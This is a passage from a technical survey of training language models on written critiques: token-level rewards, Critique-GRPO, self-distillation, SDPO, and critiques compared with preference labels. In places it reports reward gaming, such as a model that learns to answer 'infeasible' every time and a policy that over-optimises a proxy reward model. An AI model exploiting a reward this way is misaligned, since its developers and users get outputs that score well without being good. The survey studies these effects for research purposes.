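The reward model often marked different phrases from GPT-4o, especially in answers to general questions. On these, it marked only 22% of the tokens that GPT-4o marked as bad, and only 46% of the tokens it marked were among those GPT-4o marked. On code, the figures were 71% and 84%. Wang and colleagues argue that missing a bad phrase does less harm than penalising a good one. This is reasonable, but 46% is still low. Human annotators judged the reward model more favourably, accepting its critiques and markings in 82% of sampled cases for general questions and 94% for code.

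Marking more text made the results worse. When the labels covered about 70% of the tokens instead of 30%, ROUGE-L was 19.6, almost the same as before reinforcement learning. Many of the extra labels were on verbs and function words that had little to do with the summary's quality.

### Writing a critique before giving a score

A generative reward model can write a critique of the whole output and then give a score. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, describes several such systems. Auto-J learned to write evaluations from GPT-4's judgements, while DeepSeek-GRM also writes the principles behind its scores. GenRM uses the probability of answering "Yes" to a question such as "Is the answer correct?" as its reward. ILF's selector scored summaries in much the same way.

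The policy trains only on the score, so the critique helps only if it makes the score more accurate. *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (2024) tested this by giving reward models critiques written by other models. On reasoning problems from RewardBench, a standard test, a reward model based on LLaMA-7B identified the better of two answers 54.5% of the time without critiques, barely above chance, and 75.0% of the time with critiques from GPT-4-Turbo. With critiques from the much weaker LLaMA2-7B-Chat, accuracy fell to 43.1%.

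A critic can therefore make the reward model's score more or less accurate. The gain also doesn't show that the reward model learned to judge better on its own, because a critique from GPT-4-Turbo may largely reveal which answer is correct, a problem Hase and Bansal called label leakage.

A reward model can also choose the right answer for a bad reason. *EnGRICH* (2026) trains critique-writing reward models with human critiques and checks whether the models' critiques contain the same points as the human ones. GPT-5.5 turns the human feedback into a checklist and matches it with the claims in the model's critique. The score is F1 = 2M / (a + h), where M is the amount of matching content, a is the number of claims and h is the number of checklist items. If a model makes six claims and three of them fully match items on a four-item checklist, F1 is 0.6. A reward model that chose the right answer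 because it was longer would get a low F1 even if its accuracy were perfect.

### How much does the conversion lose?

In *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) order training methods by how much they compress feedback, from methods that keep the critique in the prompt to those that use preference pairs. They acknowledge that pairs lose the explanation, but think the loss is increasingly justified by how easy it is to collect judgements from models.

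That ranking is fair for a preference label on two unrelated answers. A draft–revision pair can convey much more than one bit because it also contains the repair. Simple rewards can also carry a lot of information if they apply to individual tokens. With three possible values for each token, the rewards for a 48-token summary could contain up to 76 bits, though a reward model that marks a few phrases will use far fewer.

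Showing a model which parts of its output are good or bad seems to help a lot, even without an explanation. Tayal and colleagues report that scoring each step of a solution works substantially better than scoring only its outcome, although both methods discard the words of the judgement. Text2Grad's lead over PPO with a single score is further evidence for this.

These conversions use methods that are only partly stable and well tested. DPO is widely used but can make a good revision less likely. Training with the simple unlikelihood loss failed when the loss covered too many tokens. PPO has a long record with single scores. Wang and colleagues report smoother training with rewards on phrases, but the quality of those rewards depends on the model that marks the phrases.

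Marking where a fault occurs also works poorly when the fault is an omission. Most of the human critiques in the ILF summary experiments concerned missing information, which has no tokens to penalise. Text2Grad's instructions let GPT-4o mark less important phrases as bad instead. In one example, GPT-4o complained that a summary left out a writer's fear of rejection, then marked "first time author" and "finding a good editor" as the bad phrases. The policy would learn to avoid those words without learning what to write in their place. A draft–revision pair suits such a critique better, provided the reviser added the missing fact.

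## How does written feedback enter reinforcement learning for reasoning and code?

Reinforcement learning with pass/fail rewards has nothing to learn from a problem that the model never solves. GRPO gives each answer in a group of N an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − (r₁ + … + r_N) / N

Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. If two of eight programs pass their tests, the average reward is 0.25, so the passing programs get an advantage of +0.75 and the failing ones get −0.25. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the group doesn't change the weights.

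*Critique-GRPO* describes training Qwen2.5-7B-Base by reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. Accuracy stopped rising after about 120 updates, and using eight times as many training problems didn't help. The best version still failed about 29% of its training problems in all four attempts.

Written feedback can help because it may differ between two answers that both score zero. Some of the main experiments on this used critiques written by a language model, and others used messages from running code, such as runtime errors and failed tests. None used feedback from people. A test message accurately describes the symptom but doesn't name the cause, and Tayal and colleagues warn that a model may attribute the failure to the wrong part of its program. A critique can name the cause, but it can also be wrong.

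### Learning from the second attempt

Song and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct attempt a problem, receive a critique and try again. Qwen3-235B, a model about 30 times larger, wrote the critiques, which had to be under 200 words. Its prompt contained the problem and the attempt but no reference answer.

Applying GRPO to both attempts, the obvious approach, does not reliably improve first attempts. On Knights and Knaves, a logic puzzle about who is lying, the trained model got 63.6% of its second attempts right but only 35.2% of its first, compared with 37.3% for ordinary GRPO on single attempts. The one large exception was Binary Matrix, a puzzle about distances in a grid of ones and zeros, where two-attempt training raised first-attempt accuracy to 95.0%, compared with 12.5% for ordinary GRPO.

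Their first method, self-distillation, uses the second attempt as a training target for the first. Let x be the task, y₀ the draft, f the critique and y₁ the revision. The model writes y₁ with x, y₀ and f in its prompt, and the update changes the probability of y₁ when the prompt contains only x:

gradient = (1/N) Σ Aᵢ · ∇ log π(y₁ᵢ | x)

This resembles ILF, but the model in training writes its own revisions, the critic responds to new drafts throughout training, and the weight Aᵢ can be negative.

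Much depends on how Aᵢ is calculated. In GRPO's usual style, it would be the revision's reward minus the average reward of all the revisions in the group. But if the critiques work well, nearly all the revisions succeed, and the advantages disappear again. When each revision succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that all N get the same reward is:

p^N + (1 − p)^N

Song and colleagues used groups of eight. With p = 0.95, the chance that all eight revisions receive the same reward is 0.95⁸ + 0.05⁸, or about 66%. About two-thirds of the groups would then have no effect, although almost every revision in them is worth imitating. With p = 0.99, the figure is 92%, so a better critic would leave fewer groups for the model to learn from.

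Song and colleagues instead subtract the average reward of the first attempts. The table compares the weights that a correct and an incorrect revision would get under each rule, assuming that the model revises all eight drafts. (In most of the experiments, the exchange ended if the first attempt was correct.)

| Correct first attempts | Correct revisions | Second-attempt average: correct / incorrect | First-attempt average: correct / incorrect | Rejection sampling: correct / incorrect |
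|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0 / none | +1 / none | +1 / none |
| 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 | +0.5 / −0.5 | +1 / 0 | +1 / 0 |
| 2 of 8 | 6 of 8 | +0.25 / −0.75 | +0.75 / −0.25 | +1 / 0 |
| 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | none / 0 | none / 0 | none / 0 |

The last column shows ILF's rule when a pass/fail test selects the revisions. The model learns to imitate only the revisions that pass. Song and colleagues derive this rule as a special case of their method, in which Aᵢ is the revision's reward with no average subtracted.

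The two rules give revisions the same weights when every first attempt fails, but different weights when the model sometimes solves the problem. In that case, self-distillation makes failed revisions less likely and imitates correct ones less strongly as the first attempts improve. In the experiments, self-distillation did better than rejection sampling on both MATH500 and Knights and Knaves. This advantage should come mainly from problems the model can already sometimes solve, since the weights differ only on those. When every first attempt and every revision fails, as in the last row, the model learns nothing from the revisions under either rule.

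### The missing importance weights

Because only one of the two prompts contains the critique, this update has the gradient bias that *FBOS-RL* describes. Multiplying each revision's term by an importance weight would correct it:

w = π(y₁ | x) / π(y₁ | x, y₀, f)

With this weight, subtracting the first-attempt average b does no harm. The average is fixed before the model writes the revision, so its contribution to the expected gradient is:

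b · Σ π(y | x, y₀, f) · w · ∇ log π(y | x) = b · Σ ∇π(y | x) = b · ∇1 = 0

The last steps hold because the probabilities of all possible outputs add up to 1. Subtracting the second-attempt average is also nearly harmless in expectation, since it only shrinks the gradient to seven-eighths of its size in a group of eight, but it fails because so many individual groups contribute nothing to the gradient.

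The weights were unusable. On AIME 2024, Song and colleagues measured the logarithm of the ratio between a token's probabilities with and without the critique in the prompt. It averaged 0.13 per token but 142 when summed over a whole revision, a factor of about 10⁶². With ratios this large, most revisions would have almost no effect, and a very rare one could outweigh all the others. Even when the size of the weights was limited, training was unstable and accuracy was lower than without weights.

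Song and colleagues dropped the weights because, in their experiments, the variance did more damage than the bias that results from dropping them. That choice is reasonable, but the cancellation above no longer applies to the algorithm they use, and the case for their final method is mostly empirical. If every revision is correct and b is 0.25, this part of the update is supervised fine-tuning on the revisions at 75% strength. The full update also includes ordinary GRPO terms for both attempts, with a weight of 0.1.

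### Adding a revision to the group

*Critique-GRPO* makes a smaller change to GRPO. If any answer in a group is correct, training uses only the original answers. If all of them fail, the group would provide no training signal, so the model revises each answer using a critique, and a few of the revisions, preferably correct ones, join the group. With eight failed answers and one correct revision, the average reward is 1/9. The revision then gets an advantage of +0.89, which makes it more likely, and each failed answer gets −0.11, which makes it less likely.

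A correct revision may contain steps the model would rarely write unaided. The method therefore gives extra weight to tokens in the revision that are unlikely without the critique, and leaves out the usual KL penalty so that the model can move towards them.

The content of the critique matters a great deal here. The researchers tried three kinds of feedback on the problems that the trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base had failed in all four attempts:

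| Feedback | Failed problems that the model could then solve |
|---|---|
| A message that the answer is wrong | 7.1% |
| The same message with the correct final answer | 6.9% |
| A model's step-by-step critique | 55.4% |

The paper calls all three types of feedback critiques, but the first is only a score put into words. Adding the correct final answer didn't improve results, presumably because the model still couldn't work out how to reach it. The step-by-step critique helped far more, even though only 60% of such critiques counted as valid. Some of its benefit may come from the critic doing part of the mathematics.

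The paper also gives a theoretical argument for critics that locate errors. Suppose a solution has L steps, with S possible choices at each. A pass/fail reward doesn't show which step was wrong, so a search may have to try up to S^L combinations. If a critique always identifies the first wrong step, the model can fix the steps one at a time, in at most about S · L attempts. For 10 steps with five choices each, that is 50 attempts instead of almost 10 million. The calculation assumes that the critic is always right and that the model keeps the correct steps when it revises. Real critics make mistakes and real models sometimes change correct steps, so the actual reduction will be much smaller.

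Qwen3-8B averaged about 4.5 points higher across eight reasoning tests when trained with Critique-GRPO than with GRPO. When the model wrote its own critiques, it scored 66.7% on AIME 2024, 16.7 points higher than with GRPO. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so that difference is five problems.

### Learning to predict the critique

The second method from Song and colleagues, feedback modelling, trains the model to write the critique itself. It adds this loss, with a weight of 0.2, to reinforcement learning on both attempts:

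L = −log π(f | x, y₀)

The prompt asks for a critique of the draft, so the model doesn't learn to answer ordinary requests with criticism. This is Weston's forward prediction, but with a language model that can generate any comment.

Song and colleagues argue that rewards provide little information early in training. If a fraction ε of the model's answers succeed, reliably estimating even the direction in which one parameter should move takes on the order of 1/ε answers. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts therefore needs about 1,000 attempts, while the critic comments on every failure. Learning to predict those comments can improve the model's answers by training the internal representation of problems and answers that it also uses to solve problems.

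The proof covers a simplified model early in training, with a fixed supply of answers. It shows that predicting critiques can change parts of the representation that rewards barely affect, but it does not show that this change raises accuracy. A model could in principle learn to recognise circular reasoning without learning to avoid it.

*Critique Fine-Tuning* (2025) uses supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. GPT-4o wrote critiques of flawed answers to mathematics questions, and other models learned to produce each critique from the question and the answer. When tested on solving problems rather than writing critiques, these models scored 4–10% higher than models trained to imitate correct answers, across six mathematics tests. The method also matched SimpleRL, a reinforcement learning system that used 140 times as much compute.

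This success depends on what the critiques contain, since the same method failed badly when Luo and colleagues used short simulated user comments. A critique from GPT-4o can contain correct mathematics, and a model that learns to write such critiques may also learn the mathematics. A comment such as "This is confusing" contains no mathematics to learn. Feedback modelling is probably less likely to fail this way because the model still practises answering problems and receives rewards for it.

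### Results with a much larger critic

Every score in the table is for a first attempt, made without a critique. Song and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct separately for each kind of task. For the MATH500 and AIME rows, they trained it on DAPO, a collection of about 17,000 competition problems.

| Test | Before training | GRPO | GRPO on both attempts | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
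|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| Shortest Path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH500 | 37.6% | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| AIME 2024 | 2.5% | 5.8% | 2.5% | 8.8% | 8.3% |
| LitBench, out of 10 | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
| WritingBench, out of 10 | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.29 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

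The gains are very large on two of the puzzles and modest on mathematics. The same software generated the training and test puzzles, so a critique of one puzzle is likely to apply to many others. On MATH500, which covers a wider range of problems, the gains over GRPO were 2.2 and 4.1 points. On AIME 2024, self-distillation's gain over GRPO was about one problem out of 30. Models judged the two writing tests, so the results may partly reflect those models' preferences.

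A critique can help when training on a reward gets stuck. In the Shortest Path task, the model must find a route through a grid or answer "infeasible" if there isn't one. Under ordinary GRPO, it ended up answering "infeasible" every time. This earned a reward whenever a grid had no route, and because the model never tried anything else, it couldn't discover a better strategy. In one exchange during training with critiques, the critic pointed out that a downward move was legal, and the model found the route on its second attempt.

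The same critique also listed every cell on the route to the destination, so Llama only had to turn the list into directions. At least some of the improvement may therefore come from the larger model solving the puzzles and passing on the solutions in its critiques. Song and colleagues didn't compare their methods with training Llama directly on the larger model's solutions, so it's unclear how much it helps to present them as critiques.

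To test whether the wording of critiques matters, they replaced each one with either "Your previous answer was correct" or "Your previous answer was incorrect". With self-distillation, full critiques led to better first and second attempts than these verdicts did, on both MATH500 and Knights and Knaves. With GRPO applied to both attempts, the choice of feedback made little difference to first attempts at Knights and Knaves.

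Feedback modelling did better on the puzzles and on MATH500, while self-distillation did better on writing. Song and colleagues suggest that critiques of reasoning are easier to predict because the feedback is "more subjective", though they presumably meant "more objective". Feedback modelling also lets the model criticise and revise its own answers after deployment. In their tests, this raised accuracy further on Knights and Knaves and MATH500, but the gains levelled off after a few rounds.

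### Using error messages to rescore the draft

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck et al., 2026) introduces self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO), which uses feedback without generating a second attempt. In the code experiments, the feedback was a runtime error or a failed test, along with a correct program from the same group of attempts if there was one, and no person or critic model wrote any of it.

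SDPO runs the same model with two prompts. The student, which has only the problem, writes an answer. The self-teacher has the problem and the feedback, and it doesn't write anything. It calculates how likely each possible next token would be at every point in the student's answer. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the self-teacher's by reducing this loss:

L = Σₜ KL( π(· | x, y₍<ₜ₎) ‖ π(· | x, f, y₍<ₜ₎) )

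Here y₍<ₜ₎ is the student's answer before token t. The update treats the self-teacher's probabilities as fixed, because otherwise the model could reduce the loss by learning to ignore the feedback.

The gradient has the same form as GRPO's, but with a separate advantage for each possible token v:

Aₜ(v) = log[ π(v | x, f, y₍<ₜ₎) / π(v | x, y₍<ₜ₎) ]

In the list example, a failed test might report that the program returned 15 instead of 9. Suppose this feedback lowers the probability of a closing bracket after `sum(lst` from 0.9 to 0.3 and raises the probability of `[` from 0.05 to 0.6. The closing bracket then gets an advantage of −1.1 and `[` gets +2.5, while earlier tokens such as `return` get values near zero. GRPO would give every token in the program the same advantage.

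CUT, the unlikelihood method, also compares a draft's probabilities under two prompts, but it only marks the draft's own tokens as acceptable or bad. SDPO can raise the probability of tokens that aren't in the draft, so it keeps some information about how to fix the draft. It can also learn from a group in which every program failed, as long as the error messages change the self-teacher's predictions usefully.

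Hübotter and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 131 recent programming-contest problems from LiveCodeBench. Accuracy rose from 27.9% to 48.8% with SDPO and to 41.2% with GRPO. Fine-tuning the model on correct programs it had written with the feedback in its prompt, a method close to ILF, raised accuracy to 42.7%. SDPO reached GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated programs.

These figures come from training and testing on the same 131 problems, as Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* Training used half of the unit tests and the evaluation used all of them. The figures show that SDPO learns these problems faster than GRPO, but they don't measure whether what it learns carries over to new ones.

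The feedback included the model's own correct programs as well as error messages. After 60 updates, accuracy was 39.9% with the code's output alone, 42.6% with the correct programs alone and 48.3% with both. Adding the original draft to the self-teacher's prompt lowered accuracy to 44.5%, because the self-teacher then tended to agree with the draft. In separate experiments on science questions and tool use, the self-teacher saw no written feedback, only correct answers from the same group, and SDPO still averaged 70.2%, compared with 66.6% for GRPO. Much of SDPO's advantage may therefore come from comparing failures with successes token by token rather than from critique-like feedback.

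The strongest evidence that the messages themselves help comes from nine very hard problems, on which Qwen3-8B had less than a 3% chance of writing at least one correct program in 64 attempts. Hübotter and colleagues trained on one problem at a time and stopped at the first success, so SDPO could learn only from error messages and failed tests. Within 2,750 attempts, SDPO found a solution 53.2% of the time, compared with 41.5% for repeated sampling and 35.6% for keeping past feedback in the prompt.

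SDPO depends on the model's ability to interpret feedback. It clearly beat GRPO on the larger Qwen3 models but only slightly on the smallest, and it did worse on Qwen2.5-1.5B. It also needs a stable self-teacher. When the self-teacher always used the student's latest weights, accuracy peaked at 36.1% and training eventually broke down. Accuracy reached 48.8% with a self-teacher frozen at the start and 49.3% with one updated slowly toward the student.

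### Shorter answers and lost reasoning

Answers usually become much shorter under SDPO. On chemistry questions, one model's answers were 11 times shorter than with GRPO and more accurate. Hübotter and colleagues regard the shorter answers as more efficient reasoning. One GRPO answer contained the word "Wait" 25 times and a remark about going in circles.

Kim and colleagues found that the same change can greatly reduce accuracy in mathematics. They ran SDPO on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model trained to reason at length, using about 14,000 competition problems. They gave the self-teacher a full solution, including its reasoning. Answers again became shorter, but accuracy fell by about 40% on the AIME 2024 competition and 15% on the AMC 2023 competition. Training with GRPO on the same problems slightly improved both scores.

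They attribute the loss to how a solution in the prompt changes the model's writing. On 100 problems of medium difficulty, answers written without help averaged 13,054 tokens and about 183 expressions of uncertainty, such as "wait", "maybe" and "check". With the full solution in the prompt, answers averaged 1,873 tokens and about 9 such expressions. A model that already has the solution doesn't need to express doubt or try alternatives. Training a model to copy that confident style makes it do less of both, even when it has no solution and needs them.

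A simpler experiment supports this and applies directly to methods like ILF. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 800 correct answers that it had written either unaided or with a solution in the prompt:

| Training answers | AIME 2024 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8% | 92.2% |
| Written without help | 51.0% | 90.9% |
| Written with the solution in the prompt | 20.2% | 65.5% |

Every training answer was correct, so a selector that checked only final answers would have accepted them all.

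To test the cause, Kim and colleagues ran GRPO with a penalty on ten words that express uncertainty. Answers became shorter and accuracy fell, though less than with SDPO. This suggests that losing such expressions is part of the problem. But the test doesn't isolate that effect, because the penalty applied even in correct answers and may have disrupted the reasoning in other ways.

Differences in the variety of problems could explain why the two groups got such different results. The chemistry dataset has only six main types of question, and the programming test reused its training problems. When Kim and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on up to 128 mathematics problems, SDPO quickly reached high scores on those problems while keeping its answers short. With 512 problems, it fell behind GRPO. Answering briefly and confidently seems to work when the model will meet the same kinds of problem again,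 but to fail when it has to explore.

The groups also differ on whether updating the self-teacher during training helps. Hübotter and colleagues got slightly better results when it slowly followed the student. Kim and colleagues found that updating it made the damage worse, because a more confident student produces a still more confident self-teacher. These results don't strictly conflict, because Kim and colleagues used a different task and a faster update rate (0.05 instead of 0.01).

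These results don't show that critiques cause the same harm. A critique usually reveals less of the answer than a full solution does, and the damage was smaller when Kim and colleagues kept only the solution's final write-up, without the reasoning. But Song and colleagues' critic sometimes supplied most of the answer, and their prompt told the model to write its revision without mentioning the critique. Training on such revisions could teach a model the same unearned confidence. Song and colleagues did not train a long-reasoning model, so their results don't show whether this would happen in one.

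### What each method requires

The methods differ in what a developer must have during training:

| Method | Source of feedback in the experiments | Numerical reward | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-distillation, Song and colleagues | A critic model | Yes | Yes |
| Feedback modelling | A critic model | Yes, for the reinforcement learning part | Yes |
| Critique-GRPO | Fixed messages or a critic model | Yes | Only when every first attempt fails |
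| SDPO | Test output and the model's own correct answers | Not in the loss, but tests identify the correct answers | No |
| Critique Fine-Tuning | GPT-4o | No | No |

All five aim to improve the answers a model gives without feedback. That may be too strict a standard for code, because a deployed model rarely gets comments from people but can often run its program, read the error and try again. Training on error messages matters most if it still improves the results after the model has been able to do this.

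Humans could hardly write critiques fast enough for most of this training. Each update in Song and colleagues' experiments used eight attempts at each of 32 problems, or 256 drafts. Annotators in the ILF summary study took about three minutes per critique, and at that pace the critiques for one update could take 13 hours to write. At least one run lasted more than 1,000 updates. Critique Fine-Tuning avoids this problem because it can train repeatedly on a fixed set of critiques, although its results come from detailed critiques written by GPT-4o.

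SDPO could make better use of a short human comment, since the method requires neither a revision nor a score. To illustrate this, Hübotter and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B the comment "Don't include n" on a function that returned the numbers from 1 to n. The self-teacher's probabilities changed mainly at the tokens that set the end of the range. They didn't train on such comments, and they leave open whether SDPO would work on open-ended tasks without an automatic test.

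## Does a critique teach more than a preference label?

A critique can contain far more information than a preference label, but it takes longer to write, and a model may learn only part of that information. Some of the experiments below favour critiques and others favour labels, but none of those on language models compares the two using the same starting model, training method and annotation time.

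People wrote the critiques in the 2023 experiments on summaries and chatbot answers, but language models wrote them in the experiments on reward models, including the largest recent one.

### What one comparison can convey

Suppose a summary has exactly one fault, which is equally likely to be any of 16. Identifying it takes log₂ 16 = 4 bits of information. A comparison has two possible outcomes and supplies at most one bit, so we need at least four comparisons. A single critique, such as "it leaves out why they separated", can be enough to identify the fault.

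Four comparisons are enough only if someone designs the pairs. The first pair could be one version of the summary with faults 1–8 repaired and another with faults 9–16 repaired. The reader's choice shows which half contains the real fault, and the next pair splits that half again. In ordinary preference data, the two summaries are independent samples that differ in many ways, so a choice between them usually gives much less than one bit of information about any particular fault.

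Errors reduce the information further. Scheurer and colleagues had 17 annotators compare summaries of ten Reddit posts, and the annotators agreed with the researchers' own choices 81% of the time. If each label is right with probability p = 0.81 and the errors are random, a label supplies at most:

1 + p · log₂ p + (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p) ≈ 0.30 bits

Reliably identifying the fault would then take at least about 13 comparisons. Critiques can be wrong too, but the study gives no corresponding error rate for them.

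A critique's length is a poor measure of how much it teaches. Twenty tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 could in principle contain about 310 bits, but most of that is choice of wording. For example, "too vague" and "not specific enough" name the same fault.

These figures are upper bounds on how much information about the fault a training method can extract from the feedback, and a method can easily extract less. In the summary experiments, about half of the revisions did not address the main point of the critique in the prompt. The critique may also contain information the model already has.

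The information may not be useful for the next task either. "Mention that she has already apologised" gives the model a lot of information about one summary but little about any other. A preference label contains very little information about that summary or others, but 5,000 labels together can be good evidence that readers like summaries with more detail.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RLBFF*, combine features of critiques and preference labels. They extract yes/no judgements from written feedback, such as whether the information is accurate and whether the code is readable, and train reward models on them. A comment that covers five such points supplies up to five bits, and the reward model also learns which point each bit refers to.

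### When richer feedback makes learning easier

*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) gives conditions under which comments make learning easier than rewards do. In its setting, a learner repeatedly chooses an action and receives a comment on it, but never sees its reward. The learner considers many hypotheses, each a complete description of the task that implies a reward for every action. After each comment, it drops the hypotheses that the comment contradicts. In the list example, "this sums every element instead of every other one" contradicts the hypothesis that the task was to sum the whole list.

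They measure difficulty with the transfer eluder dimension. Roughly, this is the length of the longest sequence of actions in which, for every action, the comments on earlier actions still leave two hypotheses that disagree about its reward. The ordinary eluder dimension is the same kind of count for a learner that sees rewards instead of comments.

One of their examples is a hidden solution with L steps and S possible choices at each step. It includes the two cases from *Critique-GRPO*, a pass/fail reward and a critique that locates the first error, and adds two more helpful kinds of feedback:

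| Feedback on an attempt | Difficulty grows with | For L = 10, S = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether every step is right | S^L | About 10 million |
| Which step is the first wrong one | S · L | 50 |
| How to correct the first wrong step | L | 10 |
| The whole correct solution | Neither | 1 |

The last column leaves out constant factors. The differences are very large, but the easiest case is a demonstration rather than a critique. The example also involves only one fixed solution, so it doesn't show whether learning it helps with the next problem.

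Their general result requires the feedback to be discriminative. Let η be the true hypothesis, η′ any other hypothesis, a an action and o a comment on it. Let ℓ measure how strongly the comment contradicts a hypothesis, with ℓ_min as its lowest possible average. The condition is that, for some constant C:

[ r_η(a) − r_η′(a) ]² ≤ C · E[ ℓ(a, o, η′) − ℓ_min ]

Comments are discriminative if, whenever a false hypothesis gives the wrong reward for an action, comments on that action contradict the hypothesis on average. Comments only about a program's style are not discriminative if the reward depends on whether the program works, because the same comments would fit a working program and a broken one. Xu and colleagues prove that learning from discriminative comments is no harder than learning from rewards, as measured by the two dimensions.

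A human critique could easily leave out how good a summary is overall. The annotators in the ILF summary study named the most important shortcoming of each draft, and a nearly perfect summary and a poor one can have the same worst fault. A preference label can add some of the missing information because it shows which of two summaries is better overall.

The theory also assumes that the learner interprets comments correctly and that the comments are unbiased, meaning that, on average, the true hypothesis fits them at least as well as any other. A critic who always asks for more detail, even when the reader doesn't want it, violates the second assumption.

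This theory describes a learner whose weights stay fixed and that uses past comments to choose its next action, so even if all the assumptions hold, it doesn't cover training on critiques. Xu and colleagues tested their algorithm, HELiX, by having Claude 3.5 Sonnet play Battleship and Minesweeper with feedback from the game. HELiX has the model generate several hypotheses and score possible moves under each one, and it did better than simply prompting the model with the history.

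The theory compares comments with a reward for each action, not with a choice between two actions. The dimension can also overstate difficulty. If a comment reveals the best action but nothing about the rewards, the dimension can be infinite even though the learner needs only one comment.

### Labels and critiques on the same summaries

The most direct test with human feedback is the ILF summary study, in which Scheurer and colleagues collected both a comparison and a critique for each of 5,000 Reddit posts. They used the comparisons to fine-tune OPT-13B, an open model, to output "Yes" for the preferred summary and "No" for the other when asked whether a summary is excellent. This reward model identified the preferred summary in 73.4% of new pairs.

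They then used it for best-of-64 sampling. The win rates below are against human-written summaries. They come from a later, separate evaluation in the same study and have standard errors of just under 2 points.

| Method | Human feedback | Summaries generated per post | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILF | 5,000 critiques | 1 | 36.0% |
| Best of 64 from text-davinci-001 | 5,000 labels | 64 | 45.1% |
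| Best of 64 from the ILF model | Both | 64 | 50.8% |

Training on preference labels did better than training on critiques, and combining the two did best. Scheurer and colleagues suggest that the model learns different things from each. That is plausible, but the three methods differ in much more than the type of feedback they use.

Generating 64 summaries and keeping the best is a large advantage in itself, and ILF alone got only one attempt. The experiment did not test choosing among 64 summaries without preference labels, for instance by prompting an untrained judge.

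The two methods also started from different models. The label method sampled summaries from the instruction-tuned text-davinci-001, whereas ILF fine-tuned the original GPT-3. With only 100 labels, the reward model's accuracy was 53.4%, barely above chance, yet best-of-64 sampling still beat ILF with 100 critiques. Much of that lead probably came from text-davinci-001, which beat the same ILF model even without a reward model to select its summaries.

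The study also did not include RLHF. Scheurer and colleagues chose best-of-N sampling because it is often competitive with RLHF and simpler to run. But RLHF would have used the labels to change the policy's weights, as ILF does with critiques, and would have produced one summary per post.

The combination beat best-of-64 sampling alone by 5.7 points, about twice the standard error of the difference if the two estimates are independent. But this comparison has a similar problem, because the combination also replaced text-davinci-001 with a GPT-3 model fine-tuned on 5,000 summaries. Fine-tuning on the unrevised drafts had already raised GPT-3's win rate above text-davinci-001's, so some of the 5.7 points may not come from the critiques. Applying best-of-64 sampling to the model fine-tuned on drafts would have shown how many.

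Labels might also have helped ILF select better revisions. In a separate test, the reward model chose revisions that beat randomly chosen ones 63.3% of the time, compared with 56.0% for the prompted judge that ILF used. A developer could therefore use critiques to produce better candidates and labels to choose between them.

The value of a label also depends on where it comes from. The reward model predicted the new annotators' choices with 68.6% accuracy when trained on 90,000 comparisons from an earlier summary dataset, and with 73.4% accuracy when trained on 5,000 of the new annotators' own comparisons. So one critique is unlikely to be equivalent to a fixed number of labels.

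### An early claim about data efficiency

In *Data-Efficient Alignment of Large Language Models with Human Feedback Through Natural Language*, Jin, Mehri and colleagues (2023) claimed that detailed critiques are easier to learn from than pairwise comparisons. They collected 1,000 responses, about a quarter written by people and the rest by fairly weak models. An annotator scored each response, described its good and bad aspects, and revised it. A second annotator checked the work.

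Jin and colleagues fine-tuned Falcon-40B-Instruct, an open model, to critique a given response and then revise it. The trained model revised ChatGPT's answers to 80 questions, and GPT-4 preferred the revisions 56.6% of the time, or 65.9% after five rounds of revision. The results are encouraging for so few training examples, but with only 80 questions, the first figure's standard error could be more than 5 points. Adding training examples helped until about 600, and the benefit levelled off from 800.

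However, the study didn't train a model on preference labels, so it can't support the claim about comparisons. The training data also included 1,000 carefully written revisions, which contain much more information than the critiques do.

The study does test whether the critiques themselves help. One model learned to write a response, a critique and a revision, while another learned to write only the response and revision. Human evaluators preferred the first model's final answers 54.0% of the time. They also preferred both models to one trained to write the revision directly, 64.0% and 58.5% of the time respectively. Most of the gain over direct imitation therefore seems to come from writing a draft first.

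Other early comparisons also don't show whether a critique teaches more than a preference label. Chain of Hindsight, for example, beat RLHF on summarization, but its feedback phrases contained little more information than the ranking.

### Critiques as training data for a reward model

Reward models normally learn from labels or scores, so researchers can use them to test what critiques add. *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* compares reward models trained on up to 5,000 human preference labels, with or without model-written critiques of both answers. It estimates that, when data is scarce, one labelled pair with a high-quality critique is worth about 40 pairs without critiques.

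That number includes the critic's help with each new judgement, and it depends on the starting model. For a 35-billion-parameter base model, GPT-4-Turbo's critiques raised average accuracy over the four parts of RewardBench from 56.5% to 68.0%. For Command R, a further-trained version of the same model, they raised accuracy only from 69.5% to 70.4%, and critiques from each of the other five critics lowered it.

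Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, instead used critiques to teach a reward model to judge without the critic's help. They were interested in tasks that have no automatic test and only a few qualified experts. An expert might judge thousands of outputs, but reinforcement learning can require more than 100,000 judgements. Their solution is to train a cheaper proxy reward model that imitates the expert, and to update it as the policy changes:

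1. The expert writes critiques and scores for some of the policy's outputs, and the proxy learns from them.
2. The policy trains by reinforcement learning on the proxy's scores.
3. After a while, the policy starts to over-optimise, producing outputs that the proxy scores highly but the expert does not.
4. The expert judges a fresh set of outputs, the proxy learns from these, and training continues.

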